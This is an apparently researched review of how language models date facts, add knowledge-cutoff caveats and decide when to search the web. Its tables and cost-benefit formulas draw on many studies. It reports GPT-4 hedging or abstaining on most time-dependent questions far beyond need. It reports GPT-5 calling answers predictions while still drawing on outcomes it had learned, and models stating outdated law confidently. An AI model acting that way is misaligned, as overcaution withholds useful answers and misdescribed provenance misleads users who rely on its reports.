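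Models can link individual facts to years when the question supplies the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and traced how the year affects the answer:

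1. They ran each model on two prompts that were identical except for the year.
2. They copied the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name from one run into the other.
3. They measured how the copied state changed the scores of the possible answers.

The copied state raised the score of the answer for its own year, lowered the score of the answer for the other year, and hardly changed the scores of answers for the remaining years. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year had therefore changed how the model represented that particular subject, rather than just adding a date to the prompt.

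Niwa and colleagues used only cases in which the model had answered correctly for at least two different years, so their results show how dated recall works when it succeeds but don't measure how often it succeeds. Their prompts also gave the model a year and had it find the answer, whereas an honest "as of" label requires the model to start with the answer and find the year. Asking the same question about each year up to the cutoff might not help, because the model can produce a name for every year, including those it has no evidence about.

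The test by Ammar Khodja and colleagues comes closer because it keeps the answer fixed and changes the date. For example, "Barack Obama" should be a more probable answer to a question about the US president in 2011 than in 1998. The five best models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave the answer a higher probability with the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. The best model avoided every error on only 6% of the facts.

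The probability the models gave to a fact fell gradually outside the period when it was true, so they could place its start and end only roughly. These facts were also easier than the football coach example, since they were well known, had lasted more than three years and were already over. A model that dates facts this roughly might be able to say "in the early 2020s", but "as of January 2023" would suggest more precision than it has.

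Training could make the dates easier to recover. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained models on text with its timestamp. This improved the models' recall of facts from the training period and the calibration of their confidence on facts from later periods. For web text, the timestamp would need to show when someone wrote the page, not when a crawler collected it, since a recent collection can contain copies that are years old.

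Zhao and colleagues tried to teach Llama 2 to date its answers. For each question, they worked backwards from 2022, asking for the answer as of each year and comparing ten sampled responses with the correct answer. The first year with a close enough match became the target year. They then trained the model to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by the target year and the answer.

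The target year is the latest one for which the model could produce the correct answer, and it can be later than the model's evidence. If Novak was still the coach in 2022, a model whose latest training data about him was from 2020 could receive the label 2022. That label would be true, but only because the researchers checked it against a list of correct answers. For a new question, the model has to predict the year without such a list.

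This method did best on a score that credits any answer that was correct in some year from 2000 to 2023. The model therefore gave more answers that had been true at some point, which can at least be dated truthfully. But the score doesn't measure whether the stated years were right, because it compares only the answers.

### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

A user or developer can also impose a date. Qian and colleagues tested this with FinDendro, their set of dated economic facts. They asked models to predict each value and to choose between "I already know the outcome" and "I do not know the outcome", then repeated the question with an instruction to assume an earlier date. For inflation in June 2023, they added "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date."

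| Model | Claimed to know: without date → with date | Right answers: without date → with date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

With the date, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but it chose the right values about as often as before. Denying knowledge was a reasonable way to follow the instruction, since nobody on 31 May could have known June's inflation figure. But a person who had only the information available in May would also have made worse predictions.

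The results for later months give a rough idea of how much worse GPT-5 does when it has to predict. With the dated instruction, it answered 39% of the questions about facts from after its effective cutoff correctly. On facts from before the cutoff, it called 99% of its answers predictions and got 82% of those right. It was evidently still using outcomes it had learned, even though the instruction led it to describe its answers as predictions.

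DeepSeek's claims to know increased, so even the effect on wording depends on the model. The experiment also used imposed dates and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how often a model gives a false date when it writes "as of" unprompted. But it does give a reason not to treat the phrase as evidence, since a model can write as if its information came from one date while drawing on information from another.

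In other tests, prompted cutoffs, which tell the model to ignore everything after a given date, had more effect on the answers themselves. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions the models could answer correctly without a cutoff. Some questions were directly about something that had changed after the imposed date. Others were about outcomes that depended on later events the question didn't mention.

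They compared a plain instruction with two expanded versions of it. One added the usual request to think step by step. The other had the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence and then briefly recall relevant facts with their years.

| Model | Type of question | Plain instruction | Step by step | Recall first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 64.7% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | Indirect | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
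| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 68.1% | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Indirect | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Direct | 80.7% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Indirect | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The figures are the share of questions that the model answered correctly for the imposed date. With the plain instruction, all three models did worse on the indirect questions, whose wording did not point to the information they were supposed to ignore. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score on these questions. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning at length brings up later events, which then influence the answer.

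The models probably did better here than on FinDendro because a direct question about the past often has an older answer they can give. For example, a model asked who was pope as of 2024 can name Francis. But when it is asked to predict June's inflation as of 31 May, there is no older answer to give, and the actual June figure it has learned affects its guess.

In a third test, a model could succeed by changing only its words. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with an imposed cutoff zero to nine years before the event. They used only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff. The model gave the required answer 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the recall prompts. The required answer was always "no", so a model could have scored 100% by saying "no" every time.

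Listing relevant facts with their years before answering may also help a model with spontaneous "as of" claims, because it makes the model look for a date that belongs to the fact. These experiments don't show whether the listed years are right. To test that, researchers could let a model choose its own "as of" dates and check whether each answer was true on that date. If the model's training data are public, as OLMo 2's are, they could also search the data for the latest document that supports each answer and compare its date with the model's.

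## When does a caveat about dates help the reader?

Even an accurate caveat about dates helps only if it changes what the reader does, as when it leads them to check an answer that has changed. If the answer is still correct, the caveat takes time to read and may make the reader distrust the answer. Experiments suggest that expressions of doubt make people more careful, but none of the main experiments tested caveats about dates.

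### GPT-4's caveats in 2023

The clearest evidence of excessive caveats is about GPT-4, a model now long out of date. In 2023, Zhang and Choi gave it the 322 time-dependent questions from SituatedQA. They report that it abstained on 86% of them overall, with a rate of 95% for questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% for questions whose answers had not. They concluded that GPT-4 overestimated how often it needed to abstain.

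These rates imply roughly the following numbers of questions:

| GPT-4's response | Answer had changed | Answer had not changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 149 | 130 | 53% |
| Answered plainly | 8 | 35 | 19% |
| All questions | 157 | 165 | 49% |

The correct answer had changed for 49% of the questions overall and for 53% of those on which GPT-4 abstained, so an abstention gave the reader little information. A plain answer was more informative, because the correct answer had changed for only 19% of those questions, but GPT-4 gave just 43 plain answers. GPT-4's choice between abstaining and answering carried about 0.04 bits of information per question about whether the correct answer had changed, compared with about 1 bit for a perfect indicator.

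According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and Choi counted a response as an abstention if it referred to the cutoff or mentioned real-time information. A correct answer with a caveat could therefore count as an abstention.

The appendix includes two ChatGPT responses that would meet this definition. When asked who the US president was in May 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that it was Joe Biden as of September 2021. It added more than 80 words around the name, including a warning that there might have been a new election. The first presidential election after the cutoff was not due until November 2024, so a model that knew the date could have ruled this out.

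When asked who had won the last NBA championship, ChatGPT said that, as of its last update, it was the Milwaukee Bucks, the 2021 champions. This caveat was useful because the Golden State Warriors had since won the June 2022 final. But the two responses opened with almost the same sentence, and both told the user to check reliable sources. The wording didn't show that one answer was almost certainly current and the other could be expected to have changed.

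Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4 with a system prompt that OpenAI's documentation recommended. The prompt included an instruction to answer as concisely as possible, a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of 12 May 2023. GPT-4 therefore had the information to work out that the two dates were 20 months apart. Including both dates in the prompt may also have made GPT-4 more likely to mention them.

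The age of the labels is a partial defense of GPT-4. They show whether an answer changed between 2018 and 2021, but the test was in 2023, so an answer in the "not changed" column could have changed by then. If the answers kept changing at the same average rate, about 31% would have changed during the 20-month gap. The table therefore shows how well GPT-4's abstentions matched past changes in the answers, not errors in GPT-4's own answers.

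Even so, GPT-4's answers included caveats about its limits on far more questions than would probably have had new answers. Whether that was excessive depends on how much the caveats burdened readers and what errors they prevented. A 31% chance that an answer had changed could justify a caveat on all of these questions if a mistake would be serious enough.

### Weighing a caveat's cost against its benefit

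A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. A caveat is worth adding if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is out of date, *r* is the chance that the caveat leads the reader to check it, *L* is the loss from acting on an outdated answer, and *c* is the cost of reading the caveat. An estimate of the fact's duration can supply *p*. The rule assumes that a reader who checks will find the current answer and avoid the whole loss.

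Suppose someone wants to settle a friendly argument about who coaches a football club. The model's cutoff was 18 months ago and coaches there last four years on average, so there is about a 31% chance that the name it gives is out of date, but an outdated name would do the person very little harm.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example with much higher stakes. In February 2025, a German tenant objects by email to the termination of his lease. Until the end of 2024, the law required a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that applied the old rule would tell the tenant that his objection was invalid, and he might give up a good defense. The numbers below are assumptions and express both losses as time.

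| | Football coach | Tenant's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is out of date (*p*) | 31% | 3% |
| Chance that the caveat leads to a check (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from an outdated answer (*L*) | 1 minute | 100 hours |
| Expected saving (*p* × *r* × *L*) | 2 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Cost of reading the caveat (*c*) | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

The tenant's caveat is worth reading, even though his answer is much less likely to be out of date than the coach's. The coach's caveat takes more time to read than it saves. A model that decided when to add a caveat only by how quickly facts change would wrongly include the coach's and leave out the tenant's.

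Checking also takes time, whether or not the answer has changed. If a check takes time *k*, the condition becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *r* × *k*.

If a quick search takes 30 seconds, the expected time spent on the caveat in the football example rises to 7 seconds, but the caveat saves only 2. If finding and reading the statute takes an hour, the tenant's expected time is just over 6 minutes, still well below the 18 minutes saved.

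Some high-stakes cases are harder to recognize because the user hasn't asked for a fact that obviously changes. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model could rely on recently outdated medical knowledge when it makes a health recommendation. The user may not see the outdated finding behind the advice.

The rule treats each caveat separately, but a caveat can also affect how readers respond to later ones. If most caveats turn out to be unnecessary, readers may stop acting on them, which lowers *r* for the answers where a check matters. A caveat on every answer also can't help readers choose which answers to check. By Bayes' rule,

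P(changed | caveat) = P(changed) × P(caveat | changed) / P(caveat).

If every answer has a caveat, P(caveat | changed) and P(caveat) are both 1, so reading the caveat doesn't affect the probability that the answer has changed. For GPT-4, the two values were 0.95 and about 0.87, so its abstentions raised that probability only slightly.

A new user can still learn from a blanket caveat that the model has a cutoff, but they need to learn this only once. A note on every answer is more informative if it varies with the question. For example, a reader has more reason to check an answer if the note says "coaches at this club change about every two years" than if it says "this figure has not changed since 1990."

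### How people respond to expressions of doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on hedges, phrases that express doubt about an answer. The researchers preregistered their experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each of the 404 people in the final sample answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked.

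Participants in three of the four groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which Kim and colleagues had adapted from real Copilot responses. The system was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the responses, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

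| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but also made them less willing to use it. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, though that is because the system was wrong half the time.

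Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or agreement between the two hedged groups, so these results don't establish that first-person wording works better. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged responses than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger with general wording (84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person wording (79.5% to 73.4%).

Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared participants' accuracy on hedged and unhedged responses, separating the questions the system got right from those it got wrong.

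| Wording | System right: without hedge → with hedge | System wrong: without hedge → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

These figures give a rough estimate of when a hedge helps on balance. With first-person wording, accuracy rises by 8.4 points when the system is wrong and falls by 3.0 when it is right. The hedge therefore raises average accuracy only if the chance that the system is wrong exceeds

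3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%.

For general wording, the threshold is about 43%. Both estimates come from only eight questions and have wide margins of error. They also count all mistakes as equally harmful, but in the tenant's case some would be more harmful than others.

Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence about how often a hedge leads people to check an answer. In the first-person group, participants reported basing their answer on their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged responses and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The 11-point difference is close to the 10% assumed in the examples above. People may check less often in daily use than in a study that asks them to find correct answers.

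### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

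People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an average AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were right. Extra background about the subject could therefore make an answer more convincing even when it includes a caveat meant to make the reader cautious.

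Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the existing responses in which the two happened to match. People's estimates in these cases were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and those in the short-answer experiments were told not to look anything up. A caveat may therefore help little unless the reader can check the answer elsewhere.

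Small differences in wording may matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* reports that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that.

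Matching words to confidence works only if the confidence is accurate. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) reports that recent models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model can also be very confident in an answer that was right at its cutoff but has since changed. If it added caveats only when it was uncertain, it would often give outdated answers without one.

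### Do people ignore standard disclaimers?

A caveat that appears on every answer resembles the standard disclaimers on financial or medical advice. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested such disclaimers with 52 people, who gave 378 sets of ratings for short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer for passages about AI warned that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete.

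Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 for small text, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for banners, and placement had no statistically significant effect. Passages without a disclaimer averaged 3.12, so participants reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that did not exist, which casts doubt on the measure.

Todkar suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, and that some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. Both are plausible, but the study provides little support for either. The evidence about banners is mainly a tiny difference on the AI passages (3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer). The claim about trust is based on participants' comments, such as one person's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

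### Why caveats about dates may work differently

None of these experiments tested caveats about dates, and no published user study appears to have done so. Some of the results may apply to them, but date caveats differ from general hedges in several ways.

"As of January 2026" gives the date the information is supposed to be from, while "I'm not sure" describes the model's confidence. Readers can combine the date with what they already know. For example, someone who remembers an election in March can tell that a minister's name from January needs checking. A reader who doesn't know how often the answer changes may learn very little from the date.

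A precise date could even increase trust, because it may look like a sign of careful research. This would be especially harmful if the model gave its cutoff as the date for an answer it had learned from a much older source. An experiment could test the effect on trust by giving people the same outdated answer with no caveat, a general hedge, a true date and a false recent date.

Kim and colleagues also used a system that was wrong half the time, whereas most answers to everyday questions may still be current. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are out of date and therefore wrong, the rest are right, and people respond to hedges as they did in the experiment. Adding hedges at random would lower accuracy by about 2 points with first-person wording and 9 points with general wording, because most of the hedges would be on correct answers.

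Participants in that experiment also saw only eight questions in one session, while regular chatbot users may see the same caveat hundreds of times. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it had trouble answering that particular question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following rules about medical advice. Frequent, identical date caveats might make the latter two explanations more common, and people who think a warning is routine have less reason to check the answer.

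### What pushes models toward and away from caveats

Training on stock disclaimers may explain why some models mention their cutoff so often. Developers fine-tune chatbots on example conversations, and a model learns to reproduce sentences that recur in them. If many examples attach the same disclaimer to questions containing words such as "current" or "last", the model may learn to add it in response to those words without learning how often the answers change. ChatGPT's responses about the president and the NBA open almost identically, which would fit this explanation.

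Zhang and Choi point out that OpenAI had not disclosed how its models learned to abstain, so this remains a hypothesis for GPT-4. A model could also learn disclaimers from another model's output. If GPT-OSS-120B gave GPT-3.5's cutoff as its own because its training text included old ChatGPT conversations, it could have learned ChatGPT's standard warnings from them too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can't lower a model's score. A model with a 69% chance of naming the right coach has an expected score of 0.69 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favor models that guess over those that abstain.

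Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses on a scale and can give partial credit, but it may still rank "I don't know" below a reasonable response that contains made-up facts. They argue that adding a few tests that reward honesty would not be enough as long as the main benchmarks penalize it.

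Their proposed solution is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the expected score is 0.38, so the model should name the coach. At 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and the expected score is −0.24, so the model should abstain.

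Kalai and colleagues showed which behavior earns the highest score, but they did not train models under different grading schemes to measure the effect. Benchmark incentives also cannot be the whole explanation, since they would not have led GPT-4 to mention its limits on 86% of Zhang and Choi's questions. A model's habits may also depend on its example conversations, people's ratings of its answers and developers' instructions to be brief.

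### How should a grader score a dated answer?

Dated claims don't fit neatly into a system with only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are incomplete and that models can express uncertainty in other ways, but they concentrate on whether a model should answer at all. Suppose a model replies that Novak was the coach as of January 2026, and he left in June. A grader has at least three options in October, each with a drawback:

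- marking the reply wrong, which gives the model no reason to include a true date;
- treating it as "I don't know", which ignores the information it contains;
- marking it right because it was true in January, which lets a model score well by giving old answers with old dates.

FreshQA, the test set by Vu and colleagues, comes close to the strictest of these options. Its relaxed grading mode checks the main answer and allows outdated details that don't affect it. Its strict mode also requires the other facts in the response to be accurate, and it gives credit to an answer with a warning such as "as of my knowledge cutoff" only if the fact clearly has not changed.

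Under either mode, a model that names last year's officeholder fails even if it correctly dates the answer. This is sensible for a test of whether models know current facts, because a user who asks who holds the office now needs the current name. But the score doesn't show whether the model warned the user or stated the old name with complete confidence. The warning also earns no extra credit when the answer is still right.

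SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, excludes questions whose answers change over time. Its graders distinguish wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt, so developers can see whether a model guesses too much. However, a model can get a perfect score without ever mentioning a date or warning that a fact may change.

A fairer scoring system for dated answers would separately rate whether the answer is current, whether it was true on the stated date, and whether the response gave an appropriate warning. The warning score would need to include questions whose answers don't change and penalize unnecessary caveats on them. Otherwise, a model could get full marks for warnings by adding the same one to every answer.

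### What newer models do

Limited recent evidence points more to missing warnings than to excessive ones. Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' cutoffs. The questions described events after the change, like the tenant's email, and the models had no web search in this part of the test. The researchers told the models to use a set phrase if the information provided was insufficient. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample.

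| Model | Used the refusal phrase | Correct outcome | Correct version of the law | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 0 of 115 | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 22 of 115 | 24% | 5% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that received a perfect score on that criterion. Both models reached the correct outcome less than half the time, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. That would be expected if they applied the old law, because the researchers chose legal changes that alter the outcome. Prior and colleagues conclude that the models rarely signaled uncertainty and usually applied the old rules with confidence.

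The refusal counts don't measure caveats directly, since a model could have answered and added that the law might have changed. The instruction to rely only on the legal texts provided was also confusing, because this part of the test provided none. Following it literally would have meant refusing every question.

Refusals in the rest of the study also had little to do with the cutoff. On 113 questions about older versions of the law, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 times without legal texts and ChatGPT-5.2 refused once. When the researchers supplied texts that the model had chosen from the statute's table of contents, Claude refused once and ChatGPT refused 15 times. Whether a model used the set phrase seems to depend more on how it interpreted the instruction than on whether it recognized that its knowledge was out of date.

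Models also differed widely in how often they declined to answer the news questions from Pęzik and colleagues. However, those questions came with an explicit instruction to admit ignorance, and they were about new events rather than answers that had changed. A model that handles them well could still name a former minister as the current one without a caveat.

No one appears to have published a count of both unnecessary and missing date caveats for the models in use in October 2026. Repeating Zhang and Choi's test would require the correct answers at each model's cutoff and on the day of the test, and a set of evergreen questions for comparison. The new test would also need to count refusals, blanket caveats and dated claims separately, because a correct answer with a short, accurate date is very different from a refusal.

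## Should a model with web search look up the answer or add a caveat?

A model that can search the web should usually look up an answer that has probably changed, because a caveat leaves that work to the reader. It shouldn't search for everything, since each search takes time and money and may turn up an old page that leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Recognizing which answers are likely to change helps the model decide when to search. Caveats are still useful when search is off, fails or finds nothing with a date.

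### When is a search worth its cost?

A small change to the rule for caveats gives a rule for searches. A search is worth running if

*L* × (*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *h*) > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the model's answer is out of date and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The chance that a search corrects an outdated answer is *s*, the chance that it spoils a current one is *h*, and *k* is the cost of the search. The figures below assume that *s* is 90%, *h* is 1% and a search takes 5 seconds.

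| | Football coach | Tenant's objection | Mountain's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is out of date (*p*) | 31% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Loss from a wrong answer (*L*) | 1 minute | 100 hours | 1 minute |
| Expected saving from a search | 16 seconds | 1.7 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| Cost of the search (*k*) | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |

A search for the coach's name is worthwhile, although a caveat was not, because the model does the checking itself.

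The tenant's result depends heavily on the quality of the search. If *h* were 5% instead of 1%, a search would spoil a correct answer 4.9% of the time and fix an outdated one only 2.7% of the time. The tenant would be better off without the search, however high the stakes.

### Zhang and Choi's selective search

In their 2023 paper, Zhang and Choi gave an early demonstration of volatility as a trigger for search. They combined two of their question-answering systems and tested them on the 322 time-dependent questions from SituatedQA:

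1. T5 answered each question from its weights.
2. The duration model estimated the chance that this answer had changed in the three years since 2018.
3. If the chance was at least 50%, the system replaced T5's answer with one from DPR, which consulted a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

| System | Questions searched | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 alone | 0% | 17.4% | 56 |
| DPR with 2021 Wikipedia, always | 100% | 19.6% | 63 |
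| T5, with DPR for answers likely to have changed | 45.7% | 20.5% | 66 |

The selective system answered three more questions correctly than constant searching did, which could easily be chance. More usefully, it did about as well with fewer than half the searches. Zhang and Choi didn't compare it with a system that searched for a random 45.7% of the questions. That system would have answered about 59 correctly on average, so choosing by duration probably added around seven correct answers.

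All three systems got about four in five questions wrong. Even with an up-to-date Wikipedia for every question, DPR usually failed to find or extract the right answer, so choosing when to search could make only a small difference. A current assistant searches and reads far better, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how much it would gain.

Newer documents also did little to correct DPR's overconfidence. Its calibration error was 0.370 with the 2021 Wikipedia, compared with 0.235 with the 2018 copy when Zhang and Choi used the duration model to lower its confidence. A system that searches still needs a way to judge whether the result is reliable.

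The 50% threshold doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Under the assumptions above, a search is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds about 10% for the football coach question and about 1% for the tenant's, but a system using the 50% threshold would run neither search.

A model can also have good reason to look up facts that don't change. When Pletenev and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B passages containing the answers to Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 63.5% on mutable questions and from 39.9% to 66.0% on evergreen ones. The gain was almost as large on the evergreen questions, presumably because there are many stable facts that a small model never learned. A larger model knows more of these facts, so a larger share of its useful searches should be ones that correct outdated answers.

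### What predicted GPT-4o's searches?

Pletenev and colleagues also studied when GPT-4o searches the web. In May 2025, they entered the 400 questions from their uncertainty test, half of them mutable, into ChatGPT's web interface and recorded which ones triggered a search. They then measured how strongly searching correlated with three kinds of predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation with searching | Share of variation explained |
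|---|---|---|
| Linguists' evergreen or mutable label | 0.77 | 59% |
| Score from the EG-E5 classifier | 0.66 | 44% |
| Uncertainty of 11 open models | 0.20 to 0.36 | 4% to 13% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.77 is high for two yes/no variables. If GPT-4o searched for about half of the questions, its choice would have matched the linguists' label on roughly 88% of all the questions. The paper doesn't give the number of searches, so the actual percentage may differ.

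Pletenev and colleagues conclude that whether a question is evergreen was the strongest predictor of when GPT-4o searched. This holds for the predictors they tested, but their uncertainty scores came from other models, such as Llama and Gemma. A question that made Llama uncertain may have been easy for GPT-4o. They did not measure GPT-4o's own uncertainty, which might have predicted its searches much better.

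The correlation can't show how GPT-4o made the choice either. The model might have estimated how quickly each answer changes, followed an instruction from OpenAI to search for current information, or reacted to words such as "latest". A separate program might also have made the decision before the question reached the model. Any of these would produce a high correlation, and outsiders can't inspect a closed product to find out which is right. Researchers could separate these explanations by rewording questions to remove the time-related words while keeping the answers just as volatile.

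Given the high correlation, someone using GPT-4o in May 2025 could have predicted fairly well when it would search on questions like these. But the searches weren't necessarily useful. GPT-4o may have searched for mutable answers that it already had right, and the analysis didn't check whether searching improved its answers.

### Missed and unnecessary searches in newer systems

A more direct test checks whether assistants search when they need to and not otherwise. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs. They added 200 general-knowledge questions, which the models answered correctly at least 98.5% of the time without searching. Each question had a "not enough information" option.

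They tested five commercial products with their own search tools, but could not reliably tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had searched. The other three differed widely:

| Product | Searched: general knowledge | Searched: recent news | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
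| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

A time cue is a year or a word such as "recent" or "today". The cues make the overall rates look better than they should, because they appeared in 117 of the news questions (58%) but only one of the general-knowledge questions (0.5%). A crude rule of searching whenever a question contained a cue would have produced those same percentages. GPT-5 mini and Grok clearly did better than that, but they did not search for about a fifth of the news questions without a cue.

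Mistral Small often gave a caveat when it could have looked up the answer. It ran no search for 152 of the news questions, and for 90 of those it replied that it didn't have enough information. It answered another 20 incorrectly. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39, so its main problem was not searching.

Part of that difference may come from the instructions. The prompt told models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a flaw in the test code. The questions also concerned new events, such as which precious metal had fallen in price by a certain amount in New Delhi. The answers to these questions don't change, so the test measures whether models search for facts they never learned, which is easier for them than noticing that a familiar answer has changed.

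Assistants differ just as much on ordinary requests. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. When a prompt led to a search, they also collected a response with search disabled, and a language model rated the accuracy of both responses out of 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Same prompts without search |
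|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Its responses were somewhat more complete with search than without it, but slightly less accurate and rated as less relevant. Many of its searches were therefore probably unnecessary, although these averages don't show which ones. Swapping the search instructions among three OpenAI models changed how often they searched, but the choice of model made a bigger difference.

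Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognizing when they don't need a search, because responses to the prompts they didn't search for received higher ratings, but those prompts may have been easier. To find missed searches, the researchers would have needed to force a search on the same prompts and see whether the responses improved. The prompts also covered every kind of request, so these counts don't give an error rate for time-sensitive questions.

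An agent may fail to search because of how developers trained it. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes agents that were rewarded only for the final answer and that answer from memory even when a question needs up-to-date information. Under this training, an agent gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it looked the answer up, guessed it, or remembered information that happened to be current.

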